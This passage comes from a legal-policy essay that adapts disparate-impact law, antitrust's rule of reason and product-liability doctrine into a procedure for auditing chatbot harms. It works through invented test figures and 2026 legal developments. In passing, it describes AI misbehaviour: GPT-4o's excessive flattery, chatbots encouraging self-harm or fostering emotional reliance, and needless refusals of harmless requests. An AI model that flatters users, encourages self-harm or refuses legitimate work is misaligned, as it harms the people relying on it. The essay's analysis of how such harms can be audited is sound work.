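Upstart has the better argument about whether a difference exists. Comparing two models on the same data removes the variation that affects both, and it would be odd to throw that information away. But the monitor was also asking whether the difference mattered. In one experiment, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on data from the same years as its training was only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. (The monitor had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.)

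The monitor's rule bases the permitted loss on statistical uncertainty, which is a poor measure of how much a business can bear to lose because it shrinks as testing improves. The monitor calculated that with 15 portions of data instead of five, the permitted loss would have been closer to 5 points than 10, although the lenders' finances would have been the same. A better guide is how the company behaves when fairness isn't at stake. Upstart usually wanted a new model to be at least 1 point better before it would pay for an update, which suggests that a loss of half a point would hardly matter to it. By that standard, model 2's loss of 4.8 points mattered, and the argument should have been about whether a 3.6% fall in lenders' profit was worth accepting.

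The monitor also warns convincingly against the opposite extreme, which is requiring an alternative to perform exactly as well as the original. A developer trains its model to do as well as possible on its chosen measure, so nearly any alternative will do slightly worse on it. Under that requirement, a company could keep searching without ever changing its model. At the end of the monitorship, Upstart announced that it had offered its own alternative, which it claimed could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor had not validated the claim.

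### Alternatives for a frontier model

A chatbot auditor can choose from more alternatives than Upstart's monitor could, and some don't require training a new model.

| Alternative | What the developer has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Switch users back | Brings back the old version's faults |
| Changed system prompt | Rewrite the model's standing instructions | May have less effect in long conversations |
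| Further training | Train the model on better examples or ratings | May change behavior on unrelated subjects |
| Output filter | Run a second program that blocks harmful replies | Blocks some harmless replies too |
| Age limits | Estimate or check users' ages | Some teenagers get around them, and adults lose privacy |
| Withdrawing a feature | Switch it off for some or all users | Removes the benefit along with the harm |

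OpenAI used two of these measures when GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025. It first changed the system prompt, then went back to the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Anthropic's redeployment of Fable 5 shows that a developer can also change the filter alone. The challenger has to prove only that one of these measures would work well enough in this case, not that such measures are technically possible.

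A rival's safer chatbot can also be evidence, as long as it is just as useful to the same kind of user. But the rival may have more money or better data, so the challenger should try to identify what the rival does differently.

Withdrawing a feature will nearly always reduce the harm that the feature causes, so the auditor should be careful about counting it as an alternative. If the developer has proved at the second step that memory helps people finish long projects, a chatbot without memory doesn't serve that purpose. Turning memory off only in conversations about personal distress might preserve the benefit and remove most of the harm. (Product liability law has a similar idea in its "reasonable alternative design".)

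### How much usefulness an alternative may cost

An alternative performs comparably if it serves the purpose that the developer proved at the second step, with a loss no greater than a tolerance fixed before testing. In symbols, if u is the chosen measure of usefulness and t is the tolerance:

u(alternative) ≥ u(current design) − t

Whoever writes the audit's criteria should set the tolerance, t, ideally based partly on the developer's past decisions. If the developer has released updates that made its chatbot 1 point worse at programming to make it faster, it can't easily argue that losing 1 point to make it safer is unacceptable. The tolerance can be larger for more serious harms, much as Black and colleagues expect a company to bear more cost when the disparity is worse.

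Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that a chatbot has no filter on self-harm, and its developer has shown that this helps nurses and people in recovery get useful answers. The auditor runs 10,000 test conversations with people in crisis and 10,000 harmless requests on the same subject. The criteria allow needless refusals to rise by at most 1 percentage point. The challenger first proposes a strict filter, which cuts the harm rate by 60% but doubles needless refusals, and then tries two variations.

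| Design | Harmful replies in 10,000 | Needless refusals | Rise in refusals, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30 | 2.0% | |
| Strict filter | 12 | 4.0% | 1.5 to 2.5 points |
| Loose filter | 18 | 2.7% | 0.3 to 1.1 points |
| Strict filter with a second check | 13 | 2.5% | 0.1 to 0.9 points |

The strict filter fails because even the low end of its interval is above 1 point. If needless refusals had risen from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would also have doubled, but the filter would have passed easily, so doubling alone doesn't decide the result. Some people would rather weigh the 18 harmful replies avoided against the 200 extra refusals, and they would replace the separate steps with this kind of balancing.

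The result for the loose filter is less clear-cut. Its best estimate is within the tolerance, but the interval extends slightly beyond it, and the drop from 30 harmful replies to 18 is only 1.7 standard deviations. Because the challenger bears the burden of persuasion, the loose filter fails if the criteria require 95% confidence. It would pass if the challenger only had to show that the filter more likely than not stays within the tolerance and more likely than not reduces harmful replies.

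The last design works like the urine tests in Boston. A slower, more careful model rereads each reply that the filter would block and releases the harmless ones. This design keeps nearly all of the safety benefit (a 57% reduction, or 2.6 standard deviations), and the whole interval for refusals is within the tolerance. The extra computation is modest because the second model reads only the replies that the filter flags.

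The challenger has now tried three designs on the same conversations and picked the best, so some of that design's advantage may be luck. Laufer and colleagues' warning applies here, and the auditor should repeat the comparison on new conversations before accepting the result. The auditor can usually get more conversations, unlike a court with a fixed set of past loan applicants.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

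An alternative can reduce the harm in dispute but increase another harm. Upstart's monitor therefore would not recommend a model that created a large new disparity for another protected group, significantly worsened a large existing one, or predicted repayment much less accurately for some other group. The monitor ignored trivial effects on other groups, because otherwise it would have had to reject almost every alternative.

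According to OpenAI's figures, going back from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.2 would cut replies that foster emotional reliance by more than half, but rule-breaking replies about self-harm and violent wrongdoing would become more common. A challenger who looked only at emotional reliance would see GPT-5.2 as an excellent alternative. The auditor's criteria should therefore list the other harms to check and the largest acceptable increase in each.

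Harm can also move to people or products that the auditor isn't watching. If a developer bars teenagers from its chatbot, the chatbot's harm rate among teenagers falls to almost zero, but some of them may switch to a companionship app with weaker safeguards. A stricter filter may also push adults who find it condescending to such an app. The harm rate per conversation misses this shift because it excludes people who stopped using the chatbot. Researchers can measure the shift with a randomized trial if they also ask those people what they used instead.

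A developer might exaggerate this risk to avoid changing anything, since it is always possible that users will go somewhere worse. The developer should therefore have to provide evidence that they do. It has records of who stopped using the product after earlier restrictions, and it can survey some of those people.

### Who pays for the search

The Upstart search took nearly two years, even though the company cooperated. Frontier models change every few months, so an auditor who took that long would be recommending improvements to a model that nobody used any more. It makes sense to start with system prompts and filters, which a developer can test in days, and to consider further training only if those fail.

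The developer should bear most of the cost of the search. It has the model, the computing power and the staff, and it has probably tried several of the likely alternatives already. As part of its justification, it should give the auditor a record of the designs it considered and why it rejected them. The challenger could then name a limited number of others, perhaps five, for the developer to test at its own expense while the auditor watches. Limiting the number addresses the fair complaint that a search could go on forever. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model may be able to change only the system prompt and the filter, so its search should cover only those.

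The challenger would still have to persuade the auditor that one of the designs was good enough. The developer would pay for testing but would not have to prove that nothing better exists, which would preserve most of the balance that Congress chose in 1991. If the developer refuses to run a reasonable test, the auditor can treat that like any other refusal to provide evidence.

Once an alternative design has passed, the auditor should describe it to the developer in writing and set a deadline for a response, so that it is clear whether the developer "refuses to adopt" it. A developer that adopts the design by the deadline hasn't refused, but the report should still record that the earlier harm was avoidable. If the developer has released a new model in the meantime, as Upstart did, the auditor should rerun the comparison on that model to see whether the alternative is still an improvement.

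## Reaching a verdict

Under Title VII, the verdict depends on which side fails at its step. The statute has no step in which the judge weighs the size of the harm against the size of the benefit.

Antitrust courts use a similar sequence, the rule of reason, and disagree about whether it should end by weighing harms against benefits. An auditor has to take a side, because the two methods can give opposite verdicts on the same chatbot.

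### Where cases end

Employers win most disparate-impact cases. Selmi read 301 reported employment decisions from selected years between 1983 and 2002. Plaintiffs won 19.2% of the 130 appeals, but 15 of those 25 wins only sent the case back for further proceedings. They won 25.1% of the 171 trial court cases, or 16.9% excluding those in which they had only survived an attempt to end the case early. Selmi cites other studies in which plaintiffs succeeded in about 35% of employment discrimination cases in general and about 50% of civil cases.

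In half of the successful trial court cases, plaintiffs also won on claims of intentional discrimination, so even fewer plaintiffs needed the three-step test to win than the totals suggest. Selmi did not record which step ended each case. Plaintiffs seem to win almost no cases at the third step. King and Wang (2024) report that apparently no Title VII plaintiff has ever persuaded a court that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's interest in choosing staff efficiently and accurately. The Boston hair-test case reached this step but ended in a settlement.

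Housing cases look much the same. In *Is Disparate Impact Having Any Impact?*, Seicshnaydre (2013) examined 92 disparate-impact claims that reached the federal appeals courts over forty years. Plaintiffs obtained a positive outcome in 18 (20%). The appeals courts affirmed 33.3% of plaintiffs' trial-court wins, compared with 83.8% of defendants' wins.

Plaintiffs were twice as successful when they challenged a barrier to housing, such as a zoning rule that kept apartments out of a white suburb, as when they challenged a plan to improve a run-down neighborhood by demolishing homes. This may be partly because an improvement plan usually has an obvious benefit. Developers will say that most chatbot features also have one.

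The rule of reason applies to business arrangements that might help or hurt competition, such as an exclusive contract between a manufacturer and a dealer. The plaintiff first shows that the arrangement harms competition, and the defendant then shows that it also has a competitive benefit. The plaintiff can respond that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefit. In some courts, the judge or jury then weighs the harm against the benefit. Law professor Michael Carrier has counted how often federal judges reach this last step.

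| Period | Final judgments | Ended at the first step | Judge balanced harm and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 to February 1999 | 495 | 84% | 20 |
| February 1999 to May 2009 | 222 | 97% | 5 |
| May 2009 to February 2021 | 180 | About 99% | 1 |
| Whole period | 897 | 90% | 26 |

The 99% follows from the other figures in its column. Carrier and Lemley (2025) write in *Rule or Reason?* that 97% of cases in the modern era ended at the first step. That figure comes from Carrier's *The Rule of Reason* (2009) and covers only the middle period. The footnotes in *Rule or Reason?* give 90% for the period since 1977.

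In the middle period, defendants won 221 of the 222 cases. Visa and MasterCard, which had barred their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards, lost the remaining case after the court weighed the restriction's harms against its benefits.

### What win rates leave out

Carrier counted only final judgments by judges, which exaggerates how often plaintiffs fail at the first step. A defendant who wins at that step gets a final judgment immediately, but a plaintiff who wins only gets to continue, and the case isn't counted if it then settles. Selmi counted plaintiffs who survived an early motion as successful, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

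Settlements can badly distort a win rate. Suppose 100 employers are challenged over tests that harm Black applicants. Sixty have tests they can't defend, so they pay to settle. The other 40 go to court, and plaintiffs beat eight of them. The win rate is 20%, although 68 of the 100 challenges ended in a settlement or a win for the plaintiffs. Selmi thinks employers may have settled more readily over written tests, where the law was clearer, but finds it hard to believe that many settled quickly over other practices, because employers who nearly always win have little reason to pay.

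Weak claims also lower the win rate. Many plaintiffs add a disparate-impact claim to a lawsuit about something else and never develop it, and in Selmi's sample those claims always failed. The law may also have influenced employers outside court. Employers began validating their tests, and plaintiffs then found the tests harder to challenge, so a falling win rate could mean that the tests had improved.

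For these reasons, a 20% win rate does not show that four out of five challenged practices should have been upheld. Audit results will have a similar problem as long as audits are voluntary, because developers who expect to fail may not invite an auditor.

### The case for weighing everything at once

Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, makes the most thorough criticism of separate steps. *On the Design of Legal Rules* (2019) compares them with unconstrained balancing, in which the judge considers all the harm and benefit together. Kaplow concludes that separate steps lead to worse decisions, because courts sometimes clear conduct that does more harm than good and sometimes condemn conduct that does more good than harm. A second article, *Balancing Versus Structured Decision Procedures* (2019), applies the argument to antitrust and to disparate impact under Title VII.

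Both errors could easily occur in an audit. In an invented example, a companion app's chatbot never steps out of character. In 10,000 conversations with people in crisis, it encourages self-harm 60 times, compared with 10 times when the developer lets it break character. The developer proves that staying in character raises the share of other users who find their story convincing from 70% to 72%, and the audit's criteria require a gain of only 1 percentage point. The challenger proposes a version that breaks character only when it detects distress. But stories often include distressed characters, so this version interrupts too many stories and loses more quality than the criteria allow, and no other design does better.

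The feature passes all three steps. If 1% of the app's conversations involve someone in crisis, then in a million conversations the feature causes 50 more replies that encourage self-harm and about 19,800 more convincing stories, or roughly 400 stories for each harmful reply. Few people would accept that trade, but the three steps don't require weighing the harm against the benefit. Carrier and Lemley make the same objection. Under a test without balancing, a company could do $4 billion of harm to competition if that were the only way to produce a benefit worth $100,000.

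The opposite error, failing an update when the alternative may be worse for users, is less dramatic. Suppose an update to a writing assistant raises the number of replies with excessive praise from 50 to 60 per 1,000, which is enough for a prima facie case. It also raises the share of replies with a useful correction from 70% to 80%. The challenger finds an alternative design with excessive praise in 57 replies per 1,000 and useful corrections in 79.2% of replies. The loss of 0.8 points is within a tolerance of 1 point, so the update fails the test if the developer refuses to switch. But in every 1,000 replies, switching would remove three cases of excessive praise and lose eight useful corrections. Users would be better off only if one case of excessive praise does more damage than about 2.7 missing corrections.

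Kaplow also argues that separate steps give poor guidance about which evidence to collect and rely on distinctions that are often incoherent. Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is lethal. An auditor could call the refusal a harm, which the challenger has to prove, or a missing benefit, which the developer has to address. An auditor who weighs harms and benefits together doesn't have to classify the refusal.

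Following the steps in order can also waste effort. If a developer's own records show that a feature does nothing for users, even a fairly weak suspicion of harm is enough reason to remove it. But an auditor who has to finish the first step before looking at benefits might spend months measuring the harm precisely.

### What the steps are good for

Johnston (2021), in *Stepification*, traces how courts replaced older tests, in which judges balanced many factors, with multistep tests around the time of a famous 1984 decision about the powers of federal agencies. The change involved a tradeoff between strict rules and looser standards. Coenen (2014) describes how rules make decisions uniform, predictable and efficient but can produce arbitrary results, while standards allow for the details of a case but leave everyone less certain.

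Predictability matters to a developer deciding whether to release an update. The developer can compare its own test results with a published threshold, but it can't easily guess how a future auditor will weigh harmful replies against convincing stories.

Dividing the test into steps should also save money, because an examiner can stop as soon as one step fails. Carrier (2019), in *The Four-Step Rule of Reason*, defends the early steps for this reason and would have judges balance harms against benefits only when they can't avoid it. But Carrier and Lemley doubt that the parties save much. Nobody knows in advance which step will decide the case, so both sides exchange documents on every issue and may spend tens of millions of dollars on experts, and the judge then ignores most of the evidence. This criticism is weaker for cases that a judge dismisses at the outset, before the parties have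 gathered their evidence. An auditor can save more, because one team controls the order of the work and can put off the expensive search for alternatives until it has tested for harm.

The best argument for separate steps is that they limit the auditor's discretion. If the test were a single weighing of benefit against harm, an auditor who depends on the developer for its next contract could always find that the benefit outweighed the harm, and an auditor who disliked the company could always find the reverse. Separate steps still require value judgments about the minimum benefit and how much lost usefulness to tolerate, but someone has to make those judgments before the results are in, when others can object.

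### Adding a fourth step

Carrier and Lemley would keep the three steps and add balancing at the end. They reason that if the plaintiff can't show harm, there is nothing to condemn, and if the defendant can't show a benefit, nothing excuses the harm. But if the plaintiff can't find an alternative, that shows only that the benefit comes with the harm, not which is greater.

Judges mostly seem to have agreed. Carrier found 28 cases since 1977 that got past the second step. The judge balanced in 25 of them, the plaintiff won at the third step in one, and the plaintiff lost for lack of an alternative in the other two. One of those two was a lawsuit by the former basketball player Ed O'Bannon against the NCAA, which governs US college sports. Its rules kept athletes from earning anything when video games or broadcasts used their names and images. The appeals court rejected the proposed alternative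 of paying athletes up to $5,000 after college, and it didn't go on to balance. Carrier thinks the athletes would probably have won if it had, because the trial judge had found that amateurism played only a limited role in attracting fans.

The Supreme Court has since cast doubt on the fourth step, balancing, by describing a three-step rule of reason without it in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) and *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). The omission didn't affect the outcome of either case. The *American Express* plaintiffs failed at the first step, and the *Alston* athletes won at the third by showing that the NCAA could achieve its aims with much looser limits on education-related benefits. Lower courts now disagree about whether to include balancing. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, still does, while several others don't.

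*Alston* is more helpful on Kaplow's second kind of error. The Court said a business does not have to use "anything like the least restrictive means" of reaching its goals, yet it upheld a ruling against the NCAA because substantially less restrictive rules were available. Carrier and Lemley find the two positions hard to reconcile. The Ninth Circuit has a workable interpretation, though, under which an alternative counts only if it is substantially less restrictive, nearly as effective and not much more expensive. An audit could similarly require an alternative to remove at least half the harm the challenged practice added. The proposed writing assistant would then fail, because it removes only 3 of the 10 extra gushing replies.

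Adding a fourth step doesn't ensure that anyone takes it seriously. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), about Apple's control of its App Store, the Ninth Circuit said that balancing was required but would usually confirm the result of the third step. It upheld a trial decision that had declared the benefits greater than the harms without analyzing the question. One dissenting judge would have sent the case back for a proper balancing.

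To keep the weighing of harm against benefit from being an empty formality, the audit's criteria could state in advance how much benefit it takes to offset one harm. For the companion app, they might set the rate at somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 slightly better stories for each reply encouraging self-harm. The feature produces only about 400 such stories per harmful reply, so it fails at any value in that range. If the range began at 100, the result would depend on the value chosen. The challenger would then not have met the burden of persuasion, and the auditor should report that the result depends on a value judgment.

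Such a calculation looks more exact than it is. The people who enjoy the stories are mostly not the people in danger, and a single total hides that difference. Carrier and Lemley admit that balancing gets harder when the harm falls in one market and the benefit in another. Whoever sets the range should consider whether the people at risk gain anything from the feature, and should ask some of them.

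### When the first step fails

A court stops if the plaintiff can't show harm, whatever the reason. An auditor should not stop just because there is too little data to tell, which may be because the developer holds most of the evidence. If the suspected harm is serious, it makes more sense to collect more conversations or to ask the developer what the feature is for, since a developer with a good answer can give it with little effort.

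The antitrust figures also show that an indirect requirement can end a case too soon. Of the 215 cases that ended at the first step between 1999 and 2009, judges dismissed 66 because the defendant lacked market power, without discussing whether competition had suffered. An audit would have the same fault if auditors required proof that a user was injured before counting what the chatbot wrote.

*American Express* suggests another mistake, which is to make challengers, in effect, do part of the balancing before the company has justified anything. The company barred merchants from steering customers toward cheaper cards, and the plaintiffs showed an effect on merchants' fees, but the Supreme Court required proof of harm across the whole credit-card market, including cardholders. A challenger who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm more often after an update should not also have to show,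 at the first step, that the chatbot is bad for its users overall.

### Letting severity move the thresholds

How sure should an auditor be before making the developer explain itself? The answer depends on which mistake is worse. Let C be the cost of demanding a justification for a harm that turns out not to exist, and M the cost of missing a real one. If p is the probability that the harm is real, demanding a justification is worthwhile when:

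p > C / (C + M)

If missing the harm and opening a needless inquiry are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary standard in a civil lawsuit. If missing the harm would be nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. For a trivial harm, where a needless inquiry is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 80%.

The criteria can follow this formula's logic by accepting weaker statistical evidence for more serious harms, although a p-value is not the probability in the formula. They can also vary the later steps. The values in this table are only illustrations.

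| | Excessive praise | An agent deletes the wrong file | Encouraging self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance level at the first step | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Smallest increase that counts | 5 per 1,000 replies | 1 per 1,000 tasks | 5 per 10,000 crisis conversations |
| Share of the increase an alternative must remove | Half | A quarter | Any share the challenger can prove |
| Balancing after the third step | No | Yes | Yes |
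| Ceiling that no benefit excuses | None | 10 per 1,000 tasks | 20 per 10,000 crisis conversations |

A looser standard of evidence produces more false alarms, which are tolerable when the only consequence is a request for an explanation. The auditor should require stronger evidence before failing a design.

Leaving mild harms, such as overpraising a poem, out of the fourth step keeps the audit manageable, because a developer could otherwise have to argue about the moral weight of each one.

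### Harms that no benefit excuses

Antitrust law treats some conduct, such as price fixing between competitors, as illegal per se. Proof of the conduct is enough, and the judge does not consider justifications. Courts created these categories after finding in many cases that the conduct almost never had a competitive benefit. They have not added a category in decades, and Carrier and Lemley complain that judges now refuse to apply the old ones to slightly new conduct.

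An audit's list should also be short, because the developer has no way to defend a behavior that was listed by mistake. A behavior belongs on the list if it can cause grave and irreversible harm and nobody can describe a legitimate use for it. Urging someone to carry out a suicide plan they have announced meets both conditions, but stating the lethal dose of a drug does not, because nurses need to know it.

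A company can choose never to fix prices, but a chatbot's output is partly random, so it will occasionally produce almost any kind of reply. A rule that fails a model for a single instance would eventually fail every model. The practical equivalent of a per se rule is a ceiling on the harm rate that applies regardless of the benefit. The companion app, at 60 harmful replies per 10,000 crisis conversations, would exceed the ceiling in the table, so the auditor would not have to count stories. A developer that deliberately instructs or trains its model to give such replies should fail however low the harm rate is.

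A developer should sometimes keep a model in use even though it exceeds a ceiling. If the old version's harm rate was 90 and the new one's is 60, going back would increase harm. In that case, the auditor should fail the new version but leave it running and set a deadline for a fix.

Antitrust also has an intermediate procedure, the "quick look". When a restraint looks suspicious, the court first checks whether the defendant has any plausible competitive reason for it, and applies the full rule of reason only if there is one. An auditor could do the same for a grave behavior that is not on the list. If the developer can't name a purpose that the criteria accept, nobody has to search for a safer alternative.

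### What to report besides pass and fail

A one-word verdict such as "pass" could mean that an update does no extra harm, that the auditor had too few conversations to tell, or that the update does a great deal of harm but is worth it. The developer should respond differently to each.

| Finding | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| No increase in harm, in a test able to detect one | Nothing until the model changes |
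| Too little evidence | Supply more, so that the audit can continue |
| More harm, without an adequate justification | Withdraw or change the practice |
| A justified practice, but a less harmful alternative exists | Adopt the alternative |
| A justified practice without an alternative, but the harm outweighs the benefit | Withdraw the practice, or limit it to people it doesn't endanger |
| A justified practice without an alternative, and the benefit outweighs the harm | Tell users about the risk and keep looking for a safer design |
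| Harm above a ceiling | Bring it below the ceiling by a deadline, whatever the benefit |

The auditor should publish the size of the harm next to the finding, as both a rate and a number of people. For a company with 10 million crisis conversations a year, an increase of 5 per 10,000 means 5,000 more replies that encourage self-harm.

The report should also include alternatives that narrowly failed. A filter that missed the tolerance by a tenth of a point may pass after another month of work, and a competitor may already be able to use it. If the audit team disagreed, the report should include the minority's reasons, as a court's published dissent does.

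When the verdict depends on weighing benefits against harms, the most useful number to report is the ratio at which the verdict would change. For the companion app, that is about 400 better stories for each additional reply encouraging self-harm. Readers who reject the auditor's range can then apply their own, and a developer that wants to defend the feature has to say publicly that it thinks 400 better stories are worth one more such reply.

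## Where the procedure could have legal force

A developer that fails an audit can ignore the result unless a law, a regulator or a contract imposes consequences. The three steps come from disparate-impact law, which covers only discrimination and which the federal government has largely stopped enforcing. Many of the same questions about a chatbot arise under product liability law, which covers injuries from badly designed goods and doesn't require the injured person to belong to a protected group.

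### Disparate impact at the end of 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither an agency nor the president can repeal a law passed by Congress. Title VII therefore still contains the three steps.

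In June 2026 the Justice Department tried to reinterpret Title VII's disparate-impact provisions, after the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) asked whether they were constitutional as the agency applied them. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that they are not and proposes a much narrower reading. Under this reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The plaintiff would have to allege from the start facts showing that this particular practice caused the disparity, then prove that an alternative would work equally well, taking its cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's judgment would normally stand.

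Under this reading, Duke Power might have won in 1971. The opinion lists aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job-related, the same two requirements that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel would reply that Duke Power's history of segregation made its motives suspicious. The opinion also adds "equally effective" in square brackets when it quotes the statute's third step. Congress didn't write those words, and before *Wards Cove* only four justices had endorsed them, in a 1988 opinion.

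The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, and courts are free to disagree with it. Private suits such as *Mobley v. Workday* can continue. The National Law Review notes that state-law claims also survive and that some states have recently strengthened theirs. In its regulatory agenda, the EEOC projected that it would rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Other agencies that use the guidelines could still apply them.

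The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, abandoned disparate-impact enforcement on August 7, 2026. It had brought disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, more recently, had accused car dealers of "unfair discrimination" under its general consumer-protection power. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* now says that neither the Act nor that power allows such claims. It also criticizes the statistics, chiefly a method that guesses people's race from their surnames and addresses, which an auditor who counts harmful replies doesn't need. A footnote adds the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test to a list of "suspect methodologies", but Fisher's test doesn't belong there, because it is a standard way to handle small samples.

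Colorado has also weakened its rules on algorithmic discrimination. It passed a broad AI law in 2024, but Elon Musk's company X.AI challenged it in court, and an executive order in December 2025 singled it out for criticism. In May 2026, the state replaced the law before it took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains.

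Starting January 1, 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates software that materially influences decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. People must receive notice that such software is involved, and they can ask for a human review after a bad outcome. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, but the law leaves existing discrimination and product liability claims in place.

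Most chatbots fall outside the Colorado law because it exempts software that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language, provided nobody markets it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. The law's record-keeping rules are still worth copying in an audit. Developers have to keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years. Such records would have helped Facchini find out whether OpenAI had changed the model behind the name GPT-4.1.

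### The constitutional objection

The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race without an exceptionally strong reason. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the government therefore can't pressure private employers into doing so. Almost every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, and defending one in court is expensive, so an employer may decide it is safest to hire from each group at the same rate.

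Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave an exam for promotions, and white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a suit. Justice Scalia added that a conflict between disparate impact and equal protection would have to be settled sooner or later.

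To avoid that conflict, the Office of Legal Counsel treats a disparity as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, which is why its version of the test is so easy for employers to pass. If the test is meant to expose a bad motive, any sensible business reason for the practice weakens the suspicion, and so does the higher cost of an alternative.

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that Title VII has never required racial proportionality, because an employer can keep a practice it can justify. Their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), adds that the Justice Department offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the agencies that enforce these laws object that the opinion relies heavily on Scalia's concurrence,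 which no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority in *Ricci* reconciled the two parts of Title VII.

New Haven's behavior shows that the pressure on employers is real, but its strength is uncertain. Defendants win most disparate-impact cases, and an employer can be sued for throwing out test results, so quotas are a strange way to reduce legal risk. But an employer may settle or change its hiring to avoid the cost of a trial it would probably win, and court records would not show that.

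Some opponents want to go further than the Justice Department. Morenoff (2026) argues in *Title VII's Classification Bar* that no Congress ever outlawed practices merely for their disparate impact. In 1964, an Illinois official ruled against an aptitude test at Motorola because fewer Black applicants passed it. Senators feared that the federal bill would lead to similar rulings, and accepted it only after Senator Everett Dirksen added "intentionally" to the section on remedies. This history is decent evidence of what Congress wanted in 1964, but much weaker evidence about the law today, because the 1991 Act sets out when a plaintiff has established an "unlawful employment practice based on disparate impact". Morenoff answers that the 1991 Act left the original prohibition unchanged, but Congress would have had little reason to specify how to prove a violation that didn't exist.

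The Supreme Court may soon say more about disparities as evidence when it decides the Montgomery County admissions case. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests the ruling could affect employment law, although the case concerns intentional discrimination.

### Harms that involve no protected group

The constitutional objection doesn't apply to an ordinary audit of a chatbot's harm rate. A developer who wants the chatbot to encourage self-harm less often can change the filter for everybody and has no reason to sort users by race. The Office of Legal Counsel says that disparate-impact liability for age discrimination against older workers "does not raise the same problems", because courts do not treat age with the same suspicion as race. An audit that gives special attention to teenagers should therefore avoid this objection too.

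It could return if a law required developers to equalize harm rates between racial groups. A developer might then give users different safeguards according to their race, which is the kind of behavior the opinion warns about. A voluntary audit by a private organization raises less concern even then, because the Constitution mainly restrains the government. (Civil rights statutes might still apply.)

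The narrower reading of the three steps also doesn't suit an audit of a deployed AI, because it is meant to uncover a guilty motive. The requirement to prove causation is still useful. According to the opinion, an employer can't justify a practice until someone has identified it, and the same is true of a developer.

The objection also has a version unrelated to race, which is that any rule penalizing a number encourages people to manage the number. A developer could lower its rate of harmful replies by refusing to talk to anyone who sounds unhappy, which is another reason for the audit's criteria to limit needless refusals. Chatbot companies have a more serious constitutional argument based on free speech, which they have already used in product liability cases.

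### Reasonable alternative designs

A ladder that breaks because one rung was badly glued has a manufacturing defect. If every ladder of that model tips over because its base is too narrow, the design is defective, and anyone who falls can sue the maker. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarized the law on such cases in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Courts can adopt its rules but don't have to.

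Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk and its omission made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff has to prove this, but doesn't need a working prototype if an expert can show that the alternative was practical when the company sold the product. A court may consider the alternative's cost, its effect on the product's performance, and whether it would reduce consumers' choices. An alternative doesn't count if it would have prevented the plaintiff's injury but introduced an equal or greater danger.

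This is very close to the third step of an audit, including the check for harm that moves elsewhere. The Restatement also has a rough equivalent of the short list of harms that no benefit excuses. If a product is extremely dangerous and has almost no social value, such as an exploding cigar, a court may find it defective even without an alternative design. But the Restatement has no separate second step at which the maker must prove what the design is good for.

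California puts more of the burden on the maker. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground. The loader began to tip, and Barker jumped off and was hit by falling lumber. He argued that the loader should have had safety features such as stabilizing legs, a seat belt and a roll bar. The manufacturer blamed his inexperience and said the loader was not meant for steep ground. The jury found for the manufacturer, but the California Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors to ask whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use.

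Under *Barker*, a plaintiff can prove a design defect in two ways. One is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The other is to show that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and disadvantages would have been. The court put this burden on the maker because the maker has most of the evidence about those choices. In a 1994 case about a car, the same court limited the first method to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience.

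Suppose a chatbot's design contributed to an injury, and equally credible experts disagree about whether a safer filter would have ruined the product. The plaintiff would lose under the Restatement but win under the second part of *Barker*, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The audit's second step does much the same, but *Barker* also makes the developer carry the burden on alternatives and on the final balance of benefit against harm. However, the plaintiff must first prove an actual injury, which an auditor looking at a harm rate doesn't have to do.

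### The chatbot suits

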